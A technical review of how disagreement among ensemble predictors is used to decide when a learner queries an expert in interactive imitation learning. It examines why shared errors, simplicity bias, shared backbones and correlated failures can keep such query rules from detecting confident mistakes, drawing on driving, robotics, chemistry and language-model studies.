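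Training tends to push networks towards the same choice. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets in which several features predict the label but some are simpler than others. They counted a feature as simpler if the boundary needed to separate the two classes with it has fewer straight pieces. In one data set, each image is a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, so either half is enough to classify the image, but the digits are easier to tell apart.

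Shah and colleagues tested which half of each image the trained networks used by shuffling one half at a time among the test images. They scored the networks on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 means perfect separation of the classes. Shuffling the digits reduced the score to 0.5, while shuffling the vehicle photographs left it at 1.0. The networks had learned to use only the digits, although the photographs predicted the label just as well.

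The same happened with artificial data in 50 dimensions, where one feature needed a single straight boundary and each of the other 49 needed a boundary with four pieces. Networks still relied on the simplest feature when noise limited it to 95 per cent accuracy, even though any of the others would have allowed 100 per cent. They also remained confident when the complex features contradicted the simple one. An ensemble cannot use a feature that all of its networks ignore, and Shah and colleagues report that ensembles did not solve the problem on these data sets.

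These data sets exaggerate the effect by design, because they separate simple features from complex ones much more cleanly than a view of a road does. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They define one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than the networks that drive robots.

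The design of the model also matters on ordinary data. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of model on the same data and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. On small photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks were highly correlated with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model, such as random forests. On California house prices, the errors of every pair of models were positively correlated. Some of that correlation would remain even with very good models, because a district with unusual prices shifts every model's error in the same direction. The photograph results are less affected by this problem, and they suggest that similar designs lead to similar errors. The networks in an ensemble like EnsembleDAgger's are even more alike, since they differ only in their starting weights.

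### Repeating the previous action

Imitation learning has a shortcut of its own, because the expert's previous action often predicts the next one. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the system records ten frames per second. The car stays still after 299 of the 300 frames and pulls away after the last. A predictor that has learned "if the car is still, keep it still" is right 99.7 per cent of the time without using the light. This rule is also simpler than finding a traffic light in the image and recognising its colour.

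The rule fails when the learner drives. In the recordings, the car stood still because the expert had a reason to stop. The learner may stop because of a small error, and then stay stopped because it is already standing still. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) calls this the *inertia problem*, in which the car stops and never moves again. Averaged over four training runs, a larger share of test drives ended this way with more training data.

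That result matters for query rules based on disagreement, which are meant to detect a lack of data. More recordings of the same kind strengthen the shortcut because they contain more waiting at traffic lights. The four runs were also trained separately, so the problem was not due to chance in a single run. However, the study reports averages, which do not show whether networks from different runs would stop in the same places.

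The learner can infer what the car has just been doing from the changes between several recent camera images, even if it does not receive the previous action or the speed as an input. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the resulting habit of repeating the previous action the *copycat problem* and finds it in several simulated environments. An adversarial training method reduced the problem considerably in six standard control tasks, but the improvement was not yet significant when the learner worked from images.

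Copying also makes the predictors agree while the learner is driving. Suppose that at the start of the bend they output 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50. The variance is 0.02, which does not exceed the threshold in the steering example, so the learner executes the average, 0.30. That action becomes part of the input to all five predictors at the next step. If each has learned to repeat the previous action, all five now output about 0.30 regardless of the road, and the variance falls almost to zero.

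A similar problem occurs when a car has stopped for no reason. It produces the same state many times a second, and the predictors agree each time that it should stay still. The expert would label this state "go", but a learner that queries the expert only when its predictors disagree would not get that label.

*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a partial remedy. The first stage of the network explicitly learns whether the car should stop or go, and the second stage uses this to produce the driving commands. This almost eliminated timeouts, which include cases of inertia, but some failures remained at traffic lights. According to the paper, the movement of other vehicles can also sometimes get a stuck car going again.

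### A shared pretrained backbone

Many current robot policies start from a large pretrained model, and training several such models from scratch takes a lot of compute. To reduce this, an ensemble can share one pretrained network, the *backbone*, which turns the camera image into a list of features. Several small output networks then each predict an action from those features.

Predictor i outputs hᵢ(g(x)) in state x, where g is the shared backbone and hᵢ is the predictor's own output network. If the backbone produces the same features for the unfamiliar left-hand bend as for a familiar right-hand one, each output network must give the same action at both. Predictors that agree at the familiar bend therefore agree at the unfamiliar one too, whatever their starting weights. Retraining the backbone separately for each predictor loosens this constraint, but all the copies still start with the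 same mapping from images to features. SafeDAgger's safety network has a similar weakness because it takes its features from the driving network it checks.

Varga-Umbrich, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs*, ran into this difficulty with interatomic potentials. Chemists call an ensemble a *committee* and use its disagreement to choose which arrangements of atoms to label with quantum calculations, which supply the labels as the expert does in imitation learning. Varga-Umbrich and colleagues started three models from the same pretrained network and trained them on the same labelled structures in different orders. In each round, they requested labels for the five structures on which the models disagreed most, then retrained the models. They ran the experiment twice on each of three collections of structures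 from chemical reactions.

Disagreement was only weakly correlated with the actual error, in all three collections and throughout training. Giving each model its own resampled data did not fix this. The results also depended on whether the committee measured disagreement about energies or about forces:

| How the method chose structures | Energy error, summed over rounds | Force error, summed over rounds | Final energy error | Final force error |
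|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 648 | 6,490 | 6.3 | 112 |
| Disagreement about energy | 623 | 6,637 | 3.5 | 83 |
| Disagreement about forces | 951 | 5,496 | 8.0 | 68 |

Energies are in thousandths of an electronvolt and forces in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström. Choosing data by disagreement about forces gave better force predictions than random choice but worse energy predictions. Choosing by disagreement about energy gave better final results than random choice on both measures, but was slightly worse on forces over the whole process. A robot ensemble could have the same problem if its predictors disagree about one part of the action, such as speed, while the dangerous error is in the steering.

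Varga-Umbrich and colleagues also trained committees from scratch, with different starting weights, and found a similar pattern, so the shared backbone was not the only cause. Summed over the rounds, the committee's energy error was 1,803, compared with 1,212 for random choice, although the committee's final error was lower. Different starting weights alone therefore did not make disagreement a reliable guide. The committees had only three members, and a larger one might have done better.

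Li and colleagues report that models fine-tuned from the same foundation model for different tasks have substantially correlated average errors, each measured on the model's own task. This is evidence that such models do well or badly together, but the averages don't show whether they fail on the same inputs.

### Errors in the labels and missing inputs

Predictors can also share an error because it is in the expert's labels. Random errors in the labels largely cancel out. If each steering label is off by about 0.10 in a random direction, the average of 400 labels is off by about 0.005. But if the steering sensor always reads 0.05 too far to the right, the average is still off by 0.05, however many labels there are. Every predictor learns this same offset, so it does not affect the variance among their predictions.

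The expert can introduce the same kind of error. A driver who adapts to a lag in the steering, as Kelly and colleagues observed, may turn too early every time. Unlike errors from the other causes, this one can't be corrected by querying the expert again, because the expert's answer repeats it. Only a different expert or the outcome of the run could reveal it.

Missing inputs cause a different kind of shared error. The expert may react to something the learner cannot perceive, such as a siren or a car in the mirror. Suppose a siren makes the expert brake fully in one out of ten frames that look the same on the learner's camera. As with the parked car that the expert passes on either side, every predictor learns the average action, in this case braking at a tenth of full strength, which is wrong with or without the siren. If the learner does ask, the expert can handle that situation, but the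 learner still cannot tell the newly labeled frame from the others.

Predictors given different inputs can still make similar errors. Li and colleagues trained eight models of the same type on California house prices, leaving out a different input from each. The errors of all eight were moderately to strongly correlated because the remaining inputs overlapped and carried much of the same information. Two forward-facing cameras on a robot could have the same problem. If the expert is reacting to sirens, a microphone would be a more useful addition than a second forward-facing camera.

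### How well does disagreement track error?

Separately trained networks still differ in their predictions. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared image classifiers that started from different random weights with variants of a single trained network, such as earlier stages of its training or copies with some units switched off. The variants made similar predictions. Networks that started from different weights disagreed much more at the same accuracy, and the gap was wider on harder problems and with more powerful networks.

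This is good evidence that random starting weights produce real variety, but it does not show how many errors the networks share. Two classifiers that are each right on 90 per cent of the images can disagree on at most 20 per cent of them. If they made all the same mistakes, they would never disagree, so substantial disagreement proves that some of their errors differ. They can still share the errors that matter most.

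A query rule also needs disagreement to rise in unfamiliar situations. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this on image classifiers, with ten network designs trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and three trained on the larger ImageNet collection. The networks in each ensemble shared a design and differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training examples. The familiar test images came from the same collections as the training data. The unfamiliar ones were new photographs of the same classes, or versions of the familiar images with added blur, fog or noise.

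The variance of the ensembles' predictions was higher on the shifted images, which seemed to be the hoped-for result, but a single network's predictions are often less certain on such images too. Abe and colleagues measured one network's uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities it assigns to the classes, so a network that assigns all the probability to one class has an uncertainty of 0. The uncertainty of the combined prediction then equals the average uncertainty of the single networks plus the variance between their predictions.

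They next compared familiar and shifted images on which the single networks were equally uncertain. The difference in variance almost disappeared. It was about 1 per cent in the two main examples, and only a few per cent or not statistically significant in most other cases. The exceptions, such as one design's results on images with the heaviest random noise, did not follow a consistent pattern across designs and data sets.

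This result does not follow from the arithmetic, because two networks can each be completely certain and still choose different classes. Their own uncertainty is then 0 and the variance between them is 0.5. An ensemble would reveal this disagreement, which a single network cannot show. Abe and colleagues found that disagreement between confident networks was no more typical of shifted images than of familiar ones. Gaussian process regression, an exact statistical method, did show higher variance away from its data after the same adjustment, so the weakness lies in neural ensembles and not in measuring disagreement generally.

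The result applies only partly to imitation learning. A learner that outputs a single steering value has no class probabilities, so disagreement between networks may be its only measure of uncertainty. The higher variance on shifted images is still encouraging for such a learner. But if single networks are confidently wrong in an unfamiliar state, these experiments give little reason to expect several of them to disagree there. The shifted images also showed the same classes of object as the training images, while a robot may encounter things that are absent from its training data.

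Chemists can test disagreement more directly in work on interatomic potentials, because they can calculate the right answer and compare predictions with it. In their review of more than seventy studies, Chepkasov and colleagues conclude that committee disagreement correlates only weakly and unreliably with true error in several recent comparisons. In one exception they describe, an ensemble of six pretrained potentials was applied to defects in materials, and the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.88 for energy and 0.70 for forces. A rank correlation of 1 means sorting the cases by disagreement also sorts them by error, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. They recommend checking a committee on the task at hand before relying on it.

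A high rank correlation between disagreement and error can coexist with the kind of error that stalls data collection. Suppose disagreement ranks 99 of 100 states perfectly by error, but in the remaining state the predictors agree most closely and have the largest error. The rank correlation is still 0.94. The query rule would look excellent by that measure, although the learner would never ask about the worst state.

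### Language models from different developers

Large language models make many of the same mistakes, even though different companies build them with their own data and designs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

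*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found similar agreement on wrong answers in two large collections of test results. In one pair, a model from Google and a model from the company Writer both got the same 22 per cent or so of the questions wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those. The two had no publicly known connection.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made little difference. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is only rough. The models' correlations also partly reflect the events, since an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

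Choosing models from different families does little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims. They trained simple classifiers to detect from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Two models can accept the same false claim because both make many mistakes, so their accuracy matters as well as the correlation. Reading the internal activity instead of the written answers did not make the errors more independent.

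These models answer fixed questions and do not choose which states they visit, so the percentages do not transfer to a robot. The comparison is still relevant because a typical imitation ensemble is much less varied than they are. Its members usually share a design and are trained on the same demonstrations, and they often share a backbone.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. Something similar could happen to a learner that queries the expert only in states where its predictors disagree. Its new labels all come from those states, so training corrects the errors there first. The overall error rate falls, and all the predictors agree on a growing share of the remaining errors.

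## Has this failure been observed in imitation learning?

Several imitation-learning experiments contain parts of this failure, but none of the studies below documents a complete loop. A direct demonstration would have to show four things about the same region of states:

1. The predictors' disagreement is low.
2. The action they agree on is wrong.
3. The learner does not query the expert there, and no label arrives in any other way.
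4. After retraining, the learner makes the same error again.

Researchers could record all four in a simulator where the expert is a program. The program can supply the correct action in every state for measuring error, while the learner trains only on the labels it requested. The researchers would log the variance and the error in each state, retrain the learner, and return it to the same states. Published studies mostly report success rates and label counts, which aren't enough to determine why a run failed.

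A learner can fail without querying the expert even when its predictors do not share an error. The threshold may be too high. If the variance is 0.015 at a difficult bend and 0.001 on ordinary road, a threshold of 0.01 would trigger a query at the bend, but 0.02 would not. The query may also come too late, because the predictors start to disagree only once the car is leaving the road. The learner then receives labels for the recovery but not for the mistake. Some apparent errors are acceptable alternatives, such as passing a parked car on the left when the expert would pass on the right.

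### Repeated failures in DADAgger

The closest match to the full loop is a remark by Haridas and colleagues about their own method, DADAgger. In their tests, it occasionally predicted wrong actions with confidence. They warn that the learner can then skip the labels it needs, fail, and skip them again. They call a degree of independence between predictors "absolutely essential".

Haridas and colleagues draw their evidence from a simulated car-racing task in which the learner started with no data. In each of 50 rounds, the expert labelled the 10 per cent of visited states with the highest variance. The car failed in a relatively similar way in 30 of those rounds, which they say could hint at the problem.

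The paper reports no variance for the places where the car failed, so low disagreement there remains a guess. A shortage of data could also explain the repeated failures. The final data set held 746 labelled states, or about 15 per round, and a learner with so few labels can keep failing at the same turn even if it requests labels there every time. Any stall in data collection was temporary, since by about the fiftieth round the car could complete the track, as could a new policy trained only on the 746 states.

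DADAgger's predictors were also unusually alike. To save computing time, Haridas and colleagues trained a single network and ran it several times on each state with random units switched off, a technique called *dropout*. Fort and colleagues found that, with image classifiers, such variants make more similar predictions than separately trained networks do. Separately trained networks might therefore have disagreed on states where DADAgger's predictors agreed.

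Using disagreement to choose which states to label worked well in Haridas and colleagues' other experiments. They did five runs at each setting, each with an initial set of demonstrations followed by ten rounds of training. When the expert labelled 20 per cent of the visited states, chosen by disagreement, all five runs produced a policy that completed a lap, compared with two of five when the states were chosen at random. With 40 per cent labelled, random choice did equally well. Their text and table give contradictory results for random choice at 10 per cent, so that comparison is inconclusive. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, labelling 10 per cent of states gave about the same reward as labelling all of them, although neither policy matched the expert.

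### Misplaced queries in simulated driving

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, set out to replace variance as a query rule. They argue that predictors with many examples of a common situation will agree there even while they still act differently from the expert. Their method, AIM, instead learns a score for how likely the expert would be to step in if the learner took a given action in a given state. It works as follows:

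1. During the first two runs, the expert watches and corrects the learner.
2. In every state the expert has labelled, training pushes the score of the expert's action towards −1. It pushes the score of the learner's current action towards +1 if the squared distance between the two actions exceeds a tolerance ε.
3. Another training term passes scores back from each state to the one before it, so a state that leads towards a likely error also gets a high score.
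4. The learner requests a takeover when its score exceeds a threshold, which AIM keeps resetting so that about 5 per cent of the states from the learner's own driving lie above it. The expert hands back control when the squared distance falls to ε or less.

The score in a labelled state therefore stays high as long as the learner gets that state wrong, even if several predictors agree on the wrong action. In states without labels, AIM has to rely on generalisation and on the scores passed back.

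Cai and colleagues plotted variance alongside the expert's interventions during two runs in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, to show what variance fails to detect. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the expert judged that the learner needed help, but the variance stayed below the threshold that EnsembleDAgger uses to call the expert. The variance also exceeded the threshold on a curve that the learner was handling correctly. A lower threshold might have triggered a request for help when the car turned, but it would not have prevented the needless request on the curve.

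This trace comes close to showing the first three points together: low variance, unsafe driving and no request from the rule. However, it is a single event, and Cai and colleagues smoothed the curves over 20 steps, which can hide a brief spike in disagreement. They also did not follow that situation through retraining.

A second measurement covers many more states. Cai and colleagues counted a state as safety-critical if the expert's action there was a sharp turn or sudden braking, and measured how often the learner's action in these states differed from the expert's by more than the tolerance. Throughout training, AIM's learner deviated in a markedly smaller share of these states than the learners that used EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, even though AIM requested help less often than either method during the first 4,000 steps. They conclude that uncertainty rules trigger too few requests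 for help when safety is at risk.

The measurement supports that conclusion only indirectly, because it does not show whether the predictors agreed in those states or whether the learner requested labels there. A learner can request a label for a sharp turn and still need many more before it takes the turn correctly. Some of the deviations may also have been acceptable, such as braking for an obstacle that the expert would have steered around.

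The main comparison allowed each method up to 2,000 steps that required the expert's attention, then tested the learner alone on unfamiliar maps:

| Method | Steps with expert labels | Training steps in total | Success rate in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 |
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 0.61 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 3,600 | 0.60 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 0.58 |
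| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 0.82 |
| The expert itself | – | – | 0.84 |

The figures are averages over the best policy from each of five training runs. Every learner in this comparison trained only on the expert's actions during takeovers, so EnsembleDAgger's labels depended on disagreement, which they do not in the published version.

Both disagreement-based methods used their whole label budget, so neither stopped querying the expert. With EnsembleDAgger, the expert was in control for 55 per cent of all steps. The results therefore suggest that queries were misplaced, possibly with local stalls in data collection, but that collection did not stall globally. ThriftyDAgger also updated its thresholds during training, so a badly chosen fixed threshold cannot explain its result.

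HG-DAgger reached only 0.61, though with fewer than half as many labels. Its expert steps in whether or not any predictors agree, so this result makes it harder to blame shared errors. AIM without the term that passes scores back reached only 0.57, even though it still learned from the expert's actions where it was wrong. Much of AIM's advantage may therefore come from asking the expert earlier, before an error develops.

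In a simpler test on a road with traffic cones and one roadblock, ThriftyDAgger clearly queried too often. After 2,000 steps, it queried almost continuously along the straight road, while AIM queried only near the obstacles. After 4,000 steps, ThriftyDAgger was still querying near the obstacles, where AIM no longer needed help. ThriftyDAgger's predictors evidently did not agree on a wrong action there.

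The expert in all of these comparisons was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, so researchers could check its action in every state. The results do not show how a person's slower or less consistent corrections would affect the methods.

### Requests outside the moment of failure

In *MoE-DAgger* (2026), Heo, Yang and colleagues tested query rules on a real robot arm that pushes a cube along the lower or upper shelf of a fixture. The policy blends the actions of five output networks, one for each phase of the task, such as approaching, pushing and withdrawing. A component called the *router* sets their weights. When the router divides the weight between phases, the policy is uncertain which phase to carry out.

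Some indecision is normal during a transition between phases, so MoE-DAgger ignores it then. It requests a correction if the transition takes too long, if the indecision persists outside a transition, or if the router keeps returning to an earlier phase.

Heo and colleagues recorded 50 runs of each task without any intervention, and 29 runs failed on the lower shelf and 36 on the upper. For each type of failure, they defined a window in which a request counted as timely, then replayed the rules on the recordings. They adjusted each rule to trigger requests in exactly 15 runs per task, and then in exactly 25, and checked whether the first request in each run fell inside a failure's window.

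| Query rule | Timely first requests in 30 selected runs | Timely first requests in 50 selected runs | Success after retraining, lower / upper shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-DAgger | 25 (83.3%) | 40 (80.0%) | 84% / 78% |
| Disagreement between successive plans of one policy | 21 (70.0%) | 36 (72.0%) | 82% / 72% |
| Disagreement in an ensemble of three | 19 (63.3%) | 30 (60.0%) | 84% / 68% |
| Router indecision without the transition rule | 1 (3.3%) | 1 (2.0%) | 62% / 52% |

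Each rule selected its own 30 or 50 runs from the same 100 recordings. Giving the rules equal numbers of requests largely removes the threshold as an explanation for the differences. A fixed budget also rules out a global stall.

Of the ensemble's 20 misses in the larger selection, nine were requests in runs that succeeded and 11 were requests in failed runs but outside the window. The ensemble made no request in 24 of the 65 failed runs, and MoE-DAgger made none in 17. Even a perfect rule would have left 15 failed runs without a request, because it could select only 50 runs.

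So in some failed runs, disagreement gave less reason to query the expert than in nine successful runs. This resembles the first three points of a demonstration, but only for whole runs, not individual states. Most of the failures were incomplete pushes, in which many small shortfalls may add up without any single action being clearly wrong.

The results after retraining are much more favourable to the ensemble. Heo and colleagues collected new corrections with each rule, using almost equal amounts of human control time, about two minutes per task. The initial policy succeeded in 52 per cent of trials on the lower shelf and 48 per cent on the upper. Retraining on the ensemble's corrections raised these rates to 84 and 68 per cent, compared with 62 and 60 per cent for random requests and 72 and 68 per cent when an operator chose when to take over. With 50 trials per task, the difference between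 the ensemble and MoE-DAgger on the upper shelf could be due to chance.

This experiment had only one round of corrections and retraining. It shows that selecting queries by disagreement can yield useful labels in that round, but not whether the errors it missed would persist after further rounds.

### Warnings before driving errors

Uncertainty can also predict mistakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning* (Cui, Isele and colleagues, 2019) describes a system called UAIL that runs a driving network 20 times on each camera image with dropout. It combines several measures of variation in the outputs, including how much they have changed since the previous image. When the total over a short period exceeds a threshold, a human driver takes over.

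Cui and colleagues tested the score in a simulated town that was absent from the training data, on routes where the network was known to drive badly. They looked for warnings up to ten time steps (about three seconds) before a collision or lane departure. The combined score predicted these infractions better than the spread of the steering or throttle outputs alone.

Twelve people then drove the simulated car for two hours in total with each method to collect new data. The infraction rate during collection was 13.8 per cent with UAIL, 20.1 per cent when control switched at random and 19.5 per cent when the system added random noise to the driving. After retraining, UAIL's policy succeeded in 74 per cent of tests in the training town and 61 per cent in the other town. The success rates were 58 and 44 per cent with random switching, and 73 and 51 per cent with added noise.

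Uncertainty also helped in choosing among existing recordings. A policy trained on the most uncertain recordings succeeded in 68 per cent of tests in one town and 51 per cent in the other. Training on an equally large random selection gave 52 and 34 per cent, and training on all the recordings gave 55 and 40 per cent.

This is good evidence that high uncertainty often precedes trouble, even with a dropout ensemble. But it cannot show whether data collection would stall, because UAIL, like the published EnsembleDAgger, records the expert's action at every step. The uncertainty score was also only about 4 per cent higher in the unfamiliar town than in the familiar one, so it was a weak signal of unfamiliarity in general.

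### Errors that persist through training

These studies test repeated retraining less than any other part of the loop. As an exception, Li and colleagues, in their work on Reward-DAgger, put ThriftyDAgger through two rounds of corrections on four tasks with a real robot arm. ThriftyDAgger's success rate on block stacking went from 65 to 70 per cent, then fell to 55. On placing a marker in a cup, it rose from 20 to 25 per cent and stayed there. Reward-DAgger started at the same rates and rose to 80 per cent on block stacking and 40 per cent on the marker task.

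ThriftyDAgger's success rates on these two tasks suggest that it stalled, but Li and colleagues observed that it often queried the expert during runs that were already succeeding, especially in the early rounds. Each round had a fixed budget of expert actions, so needless queries left fewer actions for real failures. ThriftyDAgger improved on the other two tasks. Each policy was tested in 20 trials, so a single trial changes the success rate by 5 percentage points.

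Brantley and colleagues found a more lasting plateau in experiments on labelling words. Without the occasional checks on the classifier's decisions not to query the expert, their learner improved faster at first but levelled off at a substantially lower score on two of three tasks, recognising names and extracting key phrases. The checks made little difference on the third task, identifying parts of speech in Greek.

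Here a wrong decision not to ask did lasting damage, which supports the last three points. But the decision was not based on disagreement between predictors, and each missed query also added a wrong label to the training data. An ordinary disagreement rule leaves the state unlabelled, so its errors may be easier to undo when a useful label arrives from elsewhere.

Even the full method did not quite match a simpler learner on recognising names. Brantley and colleagues suspect that the classifier became too confident too soon about words that are not names. The simpler learner was more likely to query when it was uncertain, but the probability never fell to zero, so it could still query a state it was confident about.

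### Agents that can ask a mentor

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests when an agent asks for help in a changed environment. It uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent could succeed by running right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent learns a different goal that matched the intended one during training.

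A second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, served as the mentor. On 1,000 levels, Trinh and colleagues tested five rules that make the agent ask for help when it is unsure which action to choose. All five did better than never asking. But the agent rarely asked when it reached the coin and most often asked at the right-hand wall, after the mistake. Asking at random moments, at the same overall rate, did significantly better than all five rules.

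The agent's internal features may explain why. Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules on the test levels to find out what a good rule could achieve. The rule that received the game image asked in 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The rule that received only the agent's internal features asked in 6.1 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4 per cent when it was absent, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all.

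This is a confident error followed by a late request. It satisfies the second point and, at the coin itself, usually the third. The agent learned by reinforcement, not imitation, and the experiment included no ensemble or retraining. Still, several agents trained on the same levels could all learn to ignore the coin, and then their disagreement would not reveal the error either.

The problem extends beyond CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 ways of deciding when to ask the expert across 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. No method was best in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in advance, beat more elaborate rules in several of them.

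For comparison, they also trained rules with full access to the test environments. In 15 of the 19, rules that included the raw observation did better than those that used only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. An agent trained to act alone therefore often lacks easily usable information about when it needs help. These experiments also used no ensembles or retraining, so they concern the decision to ask for help and not the loop that may follow.

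### Low disagreement on a slippery floor

The clearest measurement of disagreement falling while error rises comes from a *world model*, which predicts the result of an action instead of choosing the action. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three such predictors on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block. They converted the predictions into block positions and compared these with the simulator's true positions over 200 runs per condition.

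When the floor became slippery partway through a run, the error in the predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal value, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times normal. A detector set to raise false alarms in 5 per cent of normal runs flagged only 2 per cent of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

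A high threshold cannot explain this result, because disagreement moved in the wrong direction. Khan and Šiljak traced the cause to the predictors' use of the pusher's own velocity. The predictors make little use of how the block responded to earlier pushes, which is where a change in friction would be visible, so all three keep making predictions suited to the old floor. Khan and Šiljak trained their ensemble for much less time than the original version of the model, but they found that the original also makes little use of the block's response.

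On familiar data, the same disagreement was a fair guide to the error one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56. An ensemble's disagreement can therefore be a useful warning in ordinary conditions but fall when conditions change. The experiment shows that disagreement can be low when the error is large, but the errors were in a model's predictions rather than an imitator's actions, and the model had no expert to ask.

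Researchers also report confident failures in robots that do choose actions. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites recent studies in which large pretrained robot policies failed overconfidently when conditions changed, sometimes ignoring the instruction and repeating a memorised movement. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the example of a robot that confidently puts an object in the wrong place. It treats such failures separately from erratic movement and uses a vision-language model to check from video whether the task is progressing. These reports make the second point plausible for current robots, but a single policy's confidence does not show that several predictors would agree, or that the error would return after retraining.

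## What would independence between predictors guarantee?

Haridas and colleagues consider a degree of independence between predictors essential to DADAgger, and every rule that queries on disagreement depends on something similar. But "independent" can refer to three different things:

- *independent seeds*: each predictor starts training from its own random weights;
- *independent data*: each predictor learns from its own sample of demonstrations;
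- *error independence*: given the state and the right action, one predictor's mistake makes another's no more likely.

An engineer can give predictors separate seeds and separate data before training, but neither ensures that the trained predictors will make independent errors. For example, five drivers can each record their own data, and all five datasets can lack the same bend because none of the drivers went there.

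A learner that acts whenever its predictors agree relies on them rarely being wrong together. Only independence between their errors limits how often they are wrong together, and how much it helps depends on how often each predictor errs in the current state.

### The ideal case

If M predictors each err with probability p in every state, and their errors are independent, all of them err with probability p^M. For five predictors with p = 0.1, this is 0.00001, or one state in 100,000. All five are right in 59 per cent of states (0.9⁵). If only one wrong action is available, the predictors are therefore wrong in about one in 59,000 of the states where they all agree.

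Agreement on a wrong action is even less likely when several wrong actions are possible. If there are four, all equally likely, the other four predictors must also match the first one's choice. This divides the probability by 4⁴, or 256, leaving about 4 in 100 million.

The learner queries the expert in the remaining 41 per cent of states, where at least one predictor differs from the rest. That takes many labels, but the share falls to 5 per cent once p reaches 0.01.

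Now suppose the five predictors make exactly the same mistakes. Each is as accurate as before, but they agree in every state and are all wrong in 10 per cent of states. Their agreement is no evidence that they are right, and the learner never queries the expert. The predictors could have different random seeds in both cases.

### When some states are harder than others

The ideal case assumes that all states are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what happens when difficulty varies. They studied *N-version programming*, in which several people separately write versions of the same program, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority's output.

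They used a function θ instead of a single error rate. θ(s) is the share of programs that fail on input s, out of all those people might write to the specification. For a learner, θ(s) is the share of predictors that err in state s, out of all those the training procedure could produce. If an engineer draws M predictors from this population separately and at random, their mistakes in any one state are independent, and the probability that all M err there is θ(s)^M. The overall probability that all M err is the average of θ(s)^M over the states the learner visits.

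This average is never smaller than p^M, where p is the average of θ. For two predictors, the difference is exactly the variance of θ:

average of θ(s)² = p² + variance of θ.

Eckhardt and Lee proved that versions fail independently over all inputs only if θ is constant, except on a set of inputs with zero probability. They illustrated this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected under independence. This is because tails on one coin makes the second condition more likely, which makes tails on the other coin more likely. Similarly, one predictor's mistake is a sign that the state is hard, which makes the others' mistakes more likely.

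The effect can be much larger than in the coin example. Suppose each predictor errs with probability 0.9 in the hardest 10 per cent of states and about 0.011 in the rest, which keeps the average at 0.1. Five predictors then all err in 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9 per cent, of states, compared with 0.001 per cent if their errors were independent. If only one wrong action is available, the five are wrong in 6.5 per cent of the cases where they all agree, which is not much better than a single predictor's 10 per cent. Reducing the joint error to 0.001 per cent would take 88 predictors.

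The model also gives an idea of how long data collection can stall at one bend. Suppose the learner retrains five predictors from scratch with new seeds every round, labels from elsewhere do not change θ at the bend, and there is only one wrong action. Each round then draws five new predictors, and a single correct one is enough to trigger a query.

| Share of possible predictors that err at the bend | Chance that all five err in one round | Chance that all five err in ten rounds running |
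|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 95% |

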